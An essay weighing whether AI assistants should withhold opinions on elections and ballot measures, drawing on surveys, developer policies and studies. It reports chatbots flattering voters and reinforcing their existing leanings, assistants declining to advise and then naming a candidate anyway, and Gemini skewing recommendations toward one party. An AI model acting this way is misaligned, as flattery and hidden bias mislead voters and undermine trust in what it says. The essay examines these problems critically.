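# Should Widely Used AI Assistants Withhold Opinions on Collective Decisions?

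## What is being asked, and what an assistant can say about a vote

Widely used AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some people now ask them about collective decisions, which are choices a group makes by counting votes, such as elections, referendums, and shareholder or committee votes. The dispute is over whether an assistant should withhold its opinion on these decisions. An assistant withholds its opinion if it declines to endorse, recommend or rank the options, even if it still gives facts. The companies that make the best-known assistants say they want them to stay politically neutral, but people disagree about what neutrality rules out, and some think an assistant with a useful opinion ought to share it.

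### Five answers to one question

Take an invented case. A town of 12,000 households will vote Yes or No on a $48 million bond, a loan that the town would repay out of taxes, to build a reservoir. The Yes campaign argues that the present supply will fail in the next long drought. The No campaign argues that the town could save as much water by mending its leaking pipes, and that the bond would raise property taxes. A resident opens an assistant and types "how should I vote?" The reply could take any of these forms, or mix them:

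1. Voting logistics. The polls open at seven on Tuesday, postal ballots have to arrive by that evening, and a Yes vote authorises the borrowing.
2. A summary of what each side says about drought, leaks and taxes.
3. A matched recommendation, which names the option that best fits the views the user has stated. The resident has said that keeping taxes down matters most, so the assistant suggests No.
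4. A claim check. The No campaign's leaflet puts the cost at $400 a year for a typical home, and the repayment schedule puts it nearer $230. The Yes campaign's story that the town ran dry four years ago is false.
5. An endorsement, a statement that one option is the best, not tied to the views of the person asking. Vote Yes, because running out of water would cost the town far more than the tax.

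A matched recommendation and an endorsement can look alike, since both end with the name of an option. But a matched recommendation depends on the user's priorities, while an endorsement is the same for everybody. A neighbour who cares more about drought than taxes, for example, would get a matched recommendation of Yes. Voting advice applications are websites, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, that use a published method to compare a user's answers on policy with the parties' positions. They produce matched recommendations and never endorsements.

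Which of the five is an "opinion" depends on who is using the word, and there are at least three common readings.

| Answer | Opinion = a view the assistant states as its own | Opinion = anything that names an option to choose | Opinion = anything that favours an option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting logistics | No | No | No |
| Summary of both sides | No | No | If it is lopsided |
| Matched recommendation | No | Yes | Yes |
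| Claim check | No | No | If one side's claims fare worse |
| Endorsement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests its models for a kind of bias that fits the first reading. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company looks for five kinds of political bias, one of which is the model expressing political opinions as its own. OpenAI also counts coverage that favours one side and unjustified refusals to answer as separate kinds of bias.

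In support of the widest reading, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no reply is perfectly neutral, and that taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. In their example, a model asked what share of a budget should go to schools may seem to endorse the current share if it replies only with that figure. Summaries are difficult for a different reason. Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and giving a weak argument equal space can make it seem stronger than it is. In the reservoir town, if a construction firm pays for the Yes campaign to put leaflets in every letterbox, an assistant that won't check the leaflets leaves their claims unchallenged.

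If that argument is right, nothing passes the widest reading, so it can't serve as a rule for what to allow. Fisher and colleagues conclude instead that neutrality comes in degrees and that developers should pick an approximation to suit the question. The claim check is the hardest case because it names no option and contains only facts, yet telling the resident that the $400 figure is wrong plainly helps the Yes side.

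Real conversations also slide from one kind of answer to another. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed a primary ballot with dozens of local contests on it and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, and Claude supplied voter guides and a description of each race. For mayor, Taylor wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, from taking one of the two places in the general election. Claude's advice was to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, and not for Nithya Raman, a member of the city council. (Bass and Raman both went through.)

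This was a matched recommendation because it started from Taylor's own aim. But it also needed a judgement about how the race stood, which Claude supplied, not Taylor. Likewise, in the reservoir vote, "you care about taxes, so vote No" is good advice only if the assistant has the tax figure right. Matching protects the user's values from the assistant's influence, but it doesn't make the assistant's facts more accurate.

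Taylor's experience doesn't seem unusual. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway.

### One adviser and a million voters

Friends have always told each other how to vote, and they are often wrong, but their mistakes add up differently from an assistant's. Suppose the reservoir vote covered a whole state, and a million voters each followed a mistaken tip from a different friend. One friend thinks the bond costs twice what it does, and another has never heard about the leaks. If the mistakes are as likely to push towards Yes as towards No, they nearly cancel in the count, and chance leaves a surplus of something like a thousand votes on one side. If the million voters had instead all followed one assistant that had misread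 the repayment schedule, all their votes would go to the same side.

That is a correlated error, a mistake many voters make together because they relied on the same source. The assistant may well be wrong less often than the friends are, but when it is wrong, the voters' mistakes do not cancel out in the count.

A shared adviser can also make a group lose private information, meaning what one voter knows and others do not. Suppose a retired pump operator knows that the old reservoir is silting up, and a farmer has seen the proposed site flood. Neither fact is on the internet, but the election result reflects both without anyone writing them down, because the pump operator votes Yes and the farmer votes No. If an assistant's confident answer persuades them to set aside what they know, the result no longer reflects it, and this can happen even when the advice is fairly good. Two bodies of theory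 show when such losses outweigh the gain from a better-informed adviser: the Condorcet jury theorem, on majorities of independent voters, and the study of information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them.

In practice, friends and assistants differ less sharply. Friends read the same newspaper and live on the same street, so their mistakes are partly correlated too, and an assistant does not give a million people the same answer. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* covers a project on this variation by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who think it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Some of the variation comes from flattery. Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through a midterm ballot with ChatGPT, calls it "a people pleaser" in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help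 them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026). Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that strengthens the voter's existing leaning: "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Because such errors follow each voter's own leaning, they shouldn't pile up on one side, but they don't make anyone better informed.

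Other errors look more likely to affect everybody at once. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times, in the story The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that current tools probably favour candidates who speak up more in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed and begun to publish more material online in the formats chatbots handle best, such as bullet points. If the No campaign in the reservoir town has the better website, every summary the assistant writes could favour No without anyone at the AI company intending it.

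Users can also bring knowledge to an assistant instead of giving it up. Before a local election, David Rand, a Cornell professor who researches AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum to an assistant and asked which candidates came closest to his values. He then checked the picks with friends who followed local politics more closely. An assistant used this way draws on information that other users' answers did not include.

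### How many people ask

Using AI to read up on a ballot is different from asking it how to vote, though news reports easily blur the two. The best recent American figures separate them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that AP-NORC, a polling centre, ran on 24–28 September 2026, before the November midterms. In the poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for. For voting logistics, the shares were 12% for how to vote and 10% for how to register. All four figures combine people who had already used AI with people who planned to, so actual use at that point was presumably lower. The margin of error is ±2.9 percentage points.

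Erikson quotes figures showing that nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026, and that one in seven were open to it. Erikson also reports that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use chatbot voting advice in October 2025. Both sets of figures come from surveys, and the details of those surveys affect how to interpret them.

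The British numbers come from *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026), which surveyed 2,137 UK adults, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The exact shares are 4.5% and 14.1%. The figure comparable to the American 21% is the 20.3% who get political information from chatbots. In the British sample, 93.1% had used a chatbot, whereas about half of American adults report doing so, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by NPR. The two countries may differ, but the gap is wide enough to suspect that the British sample overstates use in the general public. The survey also shows a concentrated market, in which 75.9% of respondents used ChatGPT and 29.7% used Gemini, the runner-up.

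The Dutch figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,220 people before the parliamentary election. AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, asked how likely they were to use a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Another 13% said maybe, and 77% thought it unlikely. Someone who only wanted to know where a party stood on housing could have answered "likely". AlgoSoc scales the result up to 1.8 million citizens, which is a tenth of the entire Dutch population, including children.

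The most direct evidence of chatbot use in a particular election comes from Scotland. In *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) report a survey they ran with the polling firm Survation in the week before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. Seven percent of respondents, and 13% of those aged 16 to 24, had used a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for. About one in ten respondents had used one to research policies or candidates, and 71% had never used one for anything to do with the election.

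So a reasonable guess for 2026 is that between 5% and 10% of voters were asking for help with the choice itself. Even a minority that small could change a close result. If 7% of voters would otherwise have split evenly, and all of them followed the same recommendation, the margin would move by seven points. An effect that large is unlikely, because not everyone would follow the recommendation, and in most elections it would differ from user to user. But many local bond votes are decided by less than seven points, and those are also the contests in which voters have the least other information.

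### Three positions

On one view, the assistant should tell the resident nothing that favours an option. It should explain how to vote and leave the rest to the campaigns and the press. Brazil's electoral court moved in this direction in March 2026 when it banned chatbot voting advice. On a second view, the assistant should set out both cases and check the claims in them without recommending Yes or No, which is close to what the large AI companies say they aim for. On the third view, it should recommend an option, by matching or by endorsement, and explain its reasons so that the resident can reject them.

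Which of these is right depends on four questions that evidence can help answer. The first is how a shared adviser affects a group's accuracy, since good advice raises it while the loss of private information lowers it. The second is how much people follow cues, because an endorsement that voters ignore does little good or harm. The third is whether different assistants make the same mistakes. If ChatGPT and Gemini misread different documents, some of their mistakes will cancel, as the friends' did. The fourth is whether anyone can enforce silence, given that Taylor needed only a sharper question to get a name out of Claude.

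## The case for saying nothing that favours an option

Most people who have publicly called for AI assistants to stay silent argue from the faults of current assistants. A week before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority urged AI companies to stop their chatbots from being used for voting advice. Its vice-president, Monique Verdier, gave the reason in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025): "their operation is not clear and verifiable." The authority had compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch voting advice applications, and found that the chatbots kept naming the same two parties. According to NL Times, the authority warned again in March 2026 because chatbots were ignoring local parties ahead of the municipal elections.

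On the day of the October election, de León, Votta and colleagues in Amsterdam pointed out that many people turn to voting aids only a few days before they vote, when they have little time to reflect. They expect chatbot users to do the same, with tools that "aren't designed, tested, or transparent enough to handle that responsibility." Stephanie Brandl, who led a Danish study of chatbot bias, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (April 2026) that nobody can verify the answers because the information behind them is "hidden behind a digital wall". Most of the models learned mainly from English-language, typically American, sources, so it is unclear how much they know about Danish politics.

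None of these three groups objects to matched recommendations as such. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens approves of StemWijzer and Kieskompas. It says that they don't give voting advice and only show which parties fit a user best, but that is a matched recommendation. It also wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, which suggests that it thinks some such systems could be acceptable. The Danish researchers object to the assistants they tested and hope for more reliable alternatives in time, so better assistants would weaken their case.

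Brazil's electoral court went further and banned AI from recommending candidates, even at a user's request. Nunes Marques, the judge who presented the new rules to the court, explains in Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) that the ban is meant to prevent algorithmic interference in how people decide their vote. That reason doesn't depend on the advice being wrong. The court's new president made a similar point, saying that AI in elections is above all a matter of trust, including trust in each citizen's freedom to form a conviction (Correio da Manhã, 2026).

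### Four arguments

These statements run together several arguments that need separating, because they have different weak points. The argument from shared error is the most familiar:

1. Very many voters consult the same few assistants.
2. If an assistant wrongly favours an option, the result is a correlated error.
3. An assistant that favours no option cannot cause one.
4. So assistants should favour no option.

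The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, accepts that chatbots could affect election results if they promoted misinformation or political bias at scale. But evidence about actual effects is hard to obtain.

The third premise holds only for an assistant that says very little. If an assistant makes no recommendation but tells every resident of the reservoir town that the bond costs twice what it does, it will still produce a correlated error. To rule that out, the assistant would have to stop discussing the bond altogether and leave residents to rely on the leaflets. The argument also includes the mistakes an assistant introduces but omits those it corrects.

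*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) reports an experiment using survey answers on tax and spending, immigration, and climate policy from 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, had to recommend a party to each person. The experiment scored how well a party fitted a voter by adding up the distances between them on each issue, weighted by how important the voter said each issue was. For a slim majority, Gemini's party fitted better than the one they had voted for, and the advice risked a worse fit in only about 10% of cases.

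But Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties. So if everyone had followed the advice, most voters would have voted for a party closer to their views, but the AfD would probably still have got more votes than those views justified. The researchers acknowledge that three issues are a thin basis for choosing a party. Even so, the result suggests that advice can help most of the people who take it and still skew the overall vote.

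The argument from political equality is about who holds the influence, whichever way they use it:

1. Citizens should have roughly equal opportunities to influence a vote.
2. A company that runs a widely used assistant can influence far more votes than any citizen can, by changing how the assistant answers.
3. The voters concerned did not choose the company's managers, and often their government has little control over the company either.
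4. So the company should not let its assistant favour an option.

If 900 residents of the reservoir town follow an assistant's endorsement of Yes, the company behind it has far more influence than a resident who spends a month knocking on doors and wins over fifteen people. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the use of commercial chatbots for voting information as a shift of power from democratic institutions and parties to private companies, though it recommends that public bodies or civil society build their own voting assistants, not that assistants stay silent. Erikson opposes a ban like Brazil's but concedes that most countries "lack sovereignty" over this source of guidance, because many popular chatbots are American-owned and the US government could interfere in foreign elections through orders or legislation. In a milder form of involvement, the US Federal Trade Commission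 has already proposed treating it as possible consumer fraud when companies steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives", according to The New Republic (2026). Such a policy could shape the political content of products that Brazilians and Danes also use.

The first premise is contested. In *What Is Equality? Part 4: Political Equality* (1987), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a citizen's impact, the difference their own vote makes, from their influence, which includes the difference they make by persuading others. Dworkin thought equal influence was the wrong goal, since reaching it would mean holding back people who persuade others with good arguments. For example, if the pump operator convinces half the town that the old reservoir is silting up, nobody has been wronged. This is a serious objection to equal influence as a general principle, but it is a weaker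 defence of an AI company's influence, because the company gained its audience by offering help with things like recipes and homework rather than by political argument.

The third argument, from accountability, concerns what happens after the advice is given:

1. Political advice is safer when rivals and journalists can see it and answer it.
2. An assistant gives its advice in private, words it differently for each user, and cannot show reliably how it arrived at it.
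3. So its mistakes and biases can go unanswered until after the vote.
4. So it should not give such advice.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Wettelijke regels voor politieke reclame*, a guide for Dutch campaigners, explains the EU rules on transparency and targeting in political advertising that took effect on 10 October 2025. Under rules of this kind, an online advertisement for the reservoir bond would have to come with information about who was behind it and how they had targeted it. An assistant's unpaid suggestion to vote Yes would probably not need such information, although it could sway more people.

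The second premise is too strong if it means that outsiders can learn nothing. The Dutch authority found a lopsided pattern by presenting the chatbots with many test voters, and newspapers reported it before the election. Erikson would build on this with regular independent audits. But an audit finds patterns across thousands of answers, and a resident who gets a bad answer won't find out. Atkinson and Saproza also warn that the biases they found are extremely difficult to trace to a cause.

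### Newspapers, unions and friends

One objection to all three arguments so far is that other people endorse freely. Newspapers have backed candidates for generations, unions tell their members how to vote, and friends tell each other how to vote over dinner. On this view, it would be strange to restrict only the AI assistant, the one adviser that can also explain the repayment schedule.

Assistants differ from newspapers, unions and friends, though. A newspaper prints its endorsement under its own name, in the same words for every reader, and a rival can answer it the next morning. A union's members elect its leaders, and everybody knows whose interests it defends. Friends advise in private, as assistants do, but each reaches only a few people. Brazil's court made a similar distinction. Its campaign rules exempt messages that individuals send each other consensually in private or in restricted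 groups, and Nunes Marques defended campaigning in the "real world" as immune to algorithms.

Users may also trust an assistant in a way they don't trust a newspaper. Theo Araujo, director of the Amsterdam School of Communication Research, told AFP for *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) that voters are likely to see chatbots as "neutral or objective sources, and consequently process their responses less critically." Some politicians encourage this trust. Flavio Bolsonaro, a candidate for Brazil's presidency, urged followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is."

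None of these features is unique to assistants. Newspaper groups have reach, friends give their opinions in private, and people take encyclopedias to be neutral. Assistants are unusual in combining all three, but a company could undo part of the combination. It could publish its endorsement of Yes with the reasons, and have the assistant give every resident that same text, so that rivals could answer it. The company would still have its reach, but so do large newspaper groups, and most democracies let them endorse. The comparison with newspapers is therefore a good objection to a blanket rule of silence, but not to a rule against private, personalised endorsements.

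### Autonomy, and whether refusal is paternalistic

The argument from autonomy is closest to what the Brazilian court had in mind:

1. A vote should express the voter's own judgement.
2. Much of that judgement consists of weighing, such as deciding how much a higher tax matters against the risk of a dry summer.
3. An assistant that names an option does the weighing for any voter who simply accepts the answer.
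4. So it should leave the naming to the voter.

The case for silence applies most clearly to endorsements. But even a recommendation matched to a voter's stated priorities requires somebody to turn "I care about taxes" into a weight. A voting advice application does this with a published formula, while an assistant does it where the voter can't see. Labelling AI content can also protect a voter's judgement, and unlike silence it leaves the material in place for the voter to assess. In an August decision about synthetic images, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) described such labelling as a way to preserve the free and conscious formation of the voter's will.

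The obvious objection is that a voter who asks for an opinion on the bond, and is politely refused for the sake of their own independence, may reasonably feel patronised. Philosophers call the general practice epistemic paternalism, a term Alvin Goldman introduced in a 1991 article. Goldman's examples include judges who keep evidence from jurors because it would probably lead them to a worse verdict. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), gives three conditions: someone interferes with another person's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve what they know or believe.

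Whether a refusal meets the first condition depends on who imposes it. A company that declines to recommend an option hardly interferes, because the resident can still ask a neighbour or another chatbot, but a law that forbids every provider to answer interferes much more.

The four arguments differ on the third condition. Those from shared error, political equality and accountability are mainly about protecting other people. If the bond passes because 900 residents followed bad advice, those who voted No pay the tax too. John Stuart Mill held in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a vote is a trust, which the voter must use for the public good. On that view, other citizens have some claim on how a voter reaches a decision. A rule that protects them isn't paternalistic, though it may be unwise or unfair.

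The autonomy argument differs in that it is meant to protect the person asking. Its defenders must hold that residents should weigh the options themselves even when they would rather not, which is hard to accept when doctors recommend treatments every day to patients who ask. Their best reply is probably Araujo's observation. If people read a chatbot's answer less critically than they would a friend's, they may hand over more of the decision than they meant to. But that is a claim about how people behave, and a warning might prevent the problem as well as a refusal would.

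### If the assistant were always right

If an assistant got every fact right and always named the option that best fitted a user's priorities, the argument from shared error would no longer apply. The accountability argument still would, because outsiders who cannot check the assistant could not tell it from a biased one. A published method or frequent audits would meet most of that concern without requiring the assistant to stay silent.

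Political equality would survive only in part, because the company could still change the assistant next month. Endorsements also have a deeper problem, because accurate facts don't settle whether the town should prefer low taxes or a secure water supply. That choice depends on values, and if the assistant endorses Yes, those values are not the voter's. A recommendation matched to the voter's own values leaves the company much less to decide.

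The autonomy argument would still apply to a perfectly accurate assistant, since it never relied on the advice being wrong. But it is also the argument most open to the charge of paternalism, so the case against such an assistant would rest largely on the company's power over what the assistant endorses. That case is narrower than the one for total silence.

If an assistant's advice were accurate, people would also lose more by its silence, and some would lose more than others. In the German experiment, Gemini's advice brought larger improvements to people with little formal education or interest in politics. Erikson notes that conventional voting advice applications attract people who already know more. Black argues in *AI and Democratic Equality* that a fair distribution of epistemic resources, roughly the means of becoming informed, is a minimum condition for equal participation. Black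 is criticising surveillance and computational propaganda, but the principle also counts against silence. In the reservoir town, a lawyer probably has a friend who has read the bond documents, while a night-shift cleaner may have only the assistant. The aim of giving citizens equal influence against companies can therefore conflict with the aim of giving all citizens equal access to help.

### Older restraints near a vote

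Democracies restrained influence on voters long before chatbots existed. In Britain, section 66A of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish an exit poll before voting ends. The usual rationale is that people who vote late should decide without knowing how others have voted. The ban applies however accurate the poll is, which makes it the best precedent for withholding accurate information. But broadcasters release the figures when voting ends at ten o'clock, so the public only has to wait. If an assistant withholds its view of the bond until then, voters can never use that view in deciding. Exit polls also report only how other people voted and give no reasons that a voter could examine.

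Pre-election silence periods are closer to the Amsterdam researchers' worry about late deciders. In France, campaigners may not distribute election material from the start of the day before the vote. This gives voters time to reflect and makes it harder to raise a claim too late for opponents to answer. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, Brazil's 2026 rules ban new AI-generated content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral says the aim is to avoid unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment.

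These periods last for days, apply to every campaign, and follow weeks of open argument. A similar rule for assistants would stop recommendations only for the last few days, much less than the Dutch authority or the Brazilian court wants. It would at least cover the period when nobody has time to correct a bad answer, though that is also when a voter who has read nothing most needs help.

A third comparison is with civil servants. The US Hatch Act of 1939 forbids federal employees to use their official authority to affect an election, so that citizens can deal with a government office without wondering whether their politics will count against them. The Dutch government similarly stays out of voting aids. *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (Ministerie van BZK, February 2026) treats them as part of the public debate, in which the state has no role. The interior ministry therefore had no means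 of acting when local media reported that AI voting aids were showing parties that did not exist. The maker of keus.nl, the site at the centre of the coverage, took it offline voluntarily, and the ministry is now looking into whether the state should have some role.

Like an official, an assistant serves people of every party, who expect equal treatment. But an official's neutrality matters so much because the official can refuse a permit or a benefit, and an assistant has no such power. The restraint on officials also generally applies only on duty, so most federal employees can still campaign in their own time. An assistant has no off-duty hours, so a rule of silence would cover everything it tells anyone about the vote. Brazil's ban on campaigning in workplaces may be a closer parallel, because it also covers private employers and limits their power over people who are not free to leave.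 Users can still stop using an assistant fairly easily, although that could change if their work comes to depend on it.

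## The case for informing voters without a verdict

Under the middle position, the assistant corrects the leaflet's $400 figure, gives the best argument on each side of the bond and leaves the choice to the resident. The night-shift cleaner gets the same help with the bond documents as the lawyer. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both say they want something like this. But they define balance differently, and neither company's election policy covers voters who directly ask which candidate to vote for.

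### What the developers have published

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterms, is mostly about logistics and misuse. ChatGPT now shows registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials. OpenAI bans political advertising on ChatGPT and prohibits campaigns from using its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It also promises that ChatGPT will be objective by default in political conversations, "with the user in control", and refers readers to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

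The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. Refusing to engage with a controversial topic also counts as steering, because OpenAI thinks such a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative." On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should describe laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance, though it should say plainly that slavery is wrong. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it may reply that it has no opinions on this but can present several perspectives. If a user insists that it pick a side, it may say it is flipping an imaginary coin.

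OpenAI cites its own power as part of the reason for this kind of restraint. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." That passage concerns instructions in general, not votes, but it resembles the argument from political equality.

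On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version kept objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. The 2025 version also required an explicit instruction to override the default, so the change looks small for voting questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar", but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance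 on difficult cases.

"How should I vote?" is arguably one of those difficult cases. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) summarises the new rule as allowing the model to take a side when asked, which is broader than letting users ask for a particular perspective. If the resident of the reservoir town types "answer as someone who wants low taxes", they have supplied a perspective, so the model can argue for No. If they type "just tell me, Yes or No", they have asked for a side without supplying any values, and going by the 2025 examples they should get the coin flip. On this reading, OpenAI's rules allow a matched recommendation but not an endorsement.

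The new guidance on context complicates this, because OpenAI now wants the model to use past conversations and stored memories to understand a user's preferences. ChatGPT might therefore already know that the resident worries about property tax. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Recommending a No vote because the resident complained about a tax bill eight months ago would come close to that. It would be safer for the assistant to ask the resident what matters to them in this vote.

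In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude's answers to help people reach their own conclusions. The company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and repeats this instruction in the text that accompanies every conversation on Claude.ai. Before launching a model, it scores how evenly the model responds to prompts from across the political spectrum. A model that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models from the first half of 2026, scored 95% and 96%.

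Anthropic's election policy has no rule on requests to endorse a side or match a voter to one. It classes writing campaign content as a legitimate use, so Claude may write the Yes campaign's leaflet and then decline to tell a resident to vote Yes. One reason to treat these differently is that the leaflet goes out under the campaign's name and the No campaign can answer it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character and conduct it wants Claude to have, calls for "professional reticence" about hot-button issues. Claude can discuss the arguments but by default withholds its own opinion, much as a professional who serves the public would. A resident who asks what Claude itself thinks of a hotly disputed bond should therefore expect a polite refusal and an offer to discuss the arguments. One reason for this caution is that copies of the same model tend to make the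 same choices, so their errors are correlated.

Anthropic also recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending it the same message and look for the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Anthropic's example is a question about dangerous household chemicals, but the exercise applies almost literally to a ballot measure, since everyone in town who asked would be told to "vote Yes". The exercise doesn't automatically favour saying less, because Anthropic tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe, and leaving 1,000 residents without the repayment schedule would also be a bad result.

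Both companies let businesses that build products on their models change the default. Anthropic lets these businesses turn off balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for debate practice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to argue against affirmative action, and the company concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI holds ChatGPT itself to a stricter standard, so a voter can expect more neutrality there than from an unfamiliar app that runs on the same model.

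Google, Meta and xAI have published less that bears directly on voters. During the 2024 elections, Google had its Gemini chatbot decline many election questions and send people to Google Search, which was closer to silence than to the middle position. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue, and reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%. xAI publishes standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, and in a 2025 version it told Grok to take a non-partisan view of subjective political questions even if the user demanded a partisan reply. These general aims don't settle what a chatbot should do when a voter describes their priorities and asks for the best fit.

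### How voting advice applications match voters

Voting advice applications have handled that request for decades. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education runs the Wahl-O-Mat, which people used more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election. A team that includes young voters and academics drafts short policy statements and sends them to the parties, which answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" and can add their reasons. The team then selects 38 statements that clearly distinguish the parties. Users respond to the same statements and can skip some or give some double weight.

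The scoring is simple enough to check by hand. An identical answer earns a party two points, an answer one step away earns one, and an opposite answer earns none. Here is an invented example with three statements, where the user cares most about cycle lanes:

| Statement | User | Party A | Points for A | Party B | Points for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build more cycle lanes | Agree (double) | Agree | 4 | Disagree | 0 |
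| Raise parking fees | Disagree | Agree | 0 | Disagree | 2 |
| Close the high street to cars | Neutral | Agree | 1 | Neutral | 2 |
| Total out of 8 | | | 5 (62.5%) | | 4 (50%) |

Without the double weight, Party B would win by four points to three, out of a possible six. One tick can change the result, but the user makes that tick, and anyone who doubts the answer can redo the sum. An assistant that matches a voter to a party in conversation has to choose which issues to ask about and how much each should count, and it may choose differently the next day.

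The method works poorly for the reservoir vote. Parties in an election state their own positions, but nobody can say on behalf of "Yes" how many dry summers the town will have. Matching a resident who fears drought to an option therefore requires a forecast of what the reservoir would do.

Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz (2021) combined 55 estimates from 22 studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*. They found that people who used the applications were more likely to report voting and to change their vote choice, with more modest evidence that they gained knowledge. The effects were smaller in experiments than in studies that compared users with non-users, perhaps because people who already plan to vote are more likely to seek out a voting website. The effect on turnout in particular is therefore probably smaller than the overall average suggests.

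In one of the better experiments, Joëlle Pianzola and colleagues (2019) randomly encouraged some Swiss voters to use smartvote, an application that matches voters with parties. Using it strengthened people's intention to vote for the party they already preferred and increased the number of parties they considered. The second effect is some comfort for anyone who worries that matching replaces a voter's judgement. The experiment also shows that a tool whose makers describe it as information can change how people intend to vote.

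### Whether neutral information helps

In a series of randomised trials with 2,858 participants, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether chatbots teach people about politics. Some participants researched political issues with a chatbot, while others searched the internet however they liked. The institute measured how far each group came to believe true statements and disbelieve false ones, and both groups improved by about the same amount. This held across the issues, models and chatbot instructions tested.

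This moderately supports the middle position. People who ask a chatbot about politics don't seem to end up worse informed than people who search, and a chatbot may be easier for someone with ten minutes before a shift. But the trials measured beliefs, not votes, and covered policy issues with plenty of material online. A bond vote in a town of 12,000 households may have only two campaign websites and a scanned PDF. An assistant could inform voters there much better than a search engine by reading the PDF, or much worse by misreading it.

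Oregon has tried a version of the middle position on ballot measures, using panels of voters instead of software. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which officially began in 2010, organisers randomly select about two dozen voters, adjusting the selection to match the electorate in age, party and other respects. The panel spends several days on one measure, questioning both campaigns and independent experts. It then writes a page of key findings and the best reasons for and against the measure, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

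*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil et al., 2018) examines one of the first reviews, which covered a ballot measure setting longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. In an online experiment, Oregon voters who read the panel's statement knew more about the measure and were less likely to support it than voters who did not. A telephone survey gave weaker results. Voters who had used the statement were more likely to have changed their minds, but the evidence that they knew more was mixed. The measure passed anyway, with about 57% of the vote.

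Readers of the 2010 statement also learned that 21 of the 24 panellists opposed the measure, which is close to a jury's recommendation. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the findings from the effect of that count, so it doesn't establish that balanced information can move votes without a recommendation. The gain in knowledge is easier to credit to the findings, since the count contains no facts about sentencing.

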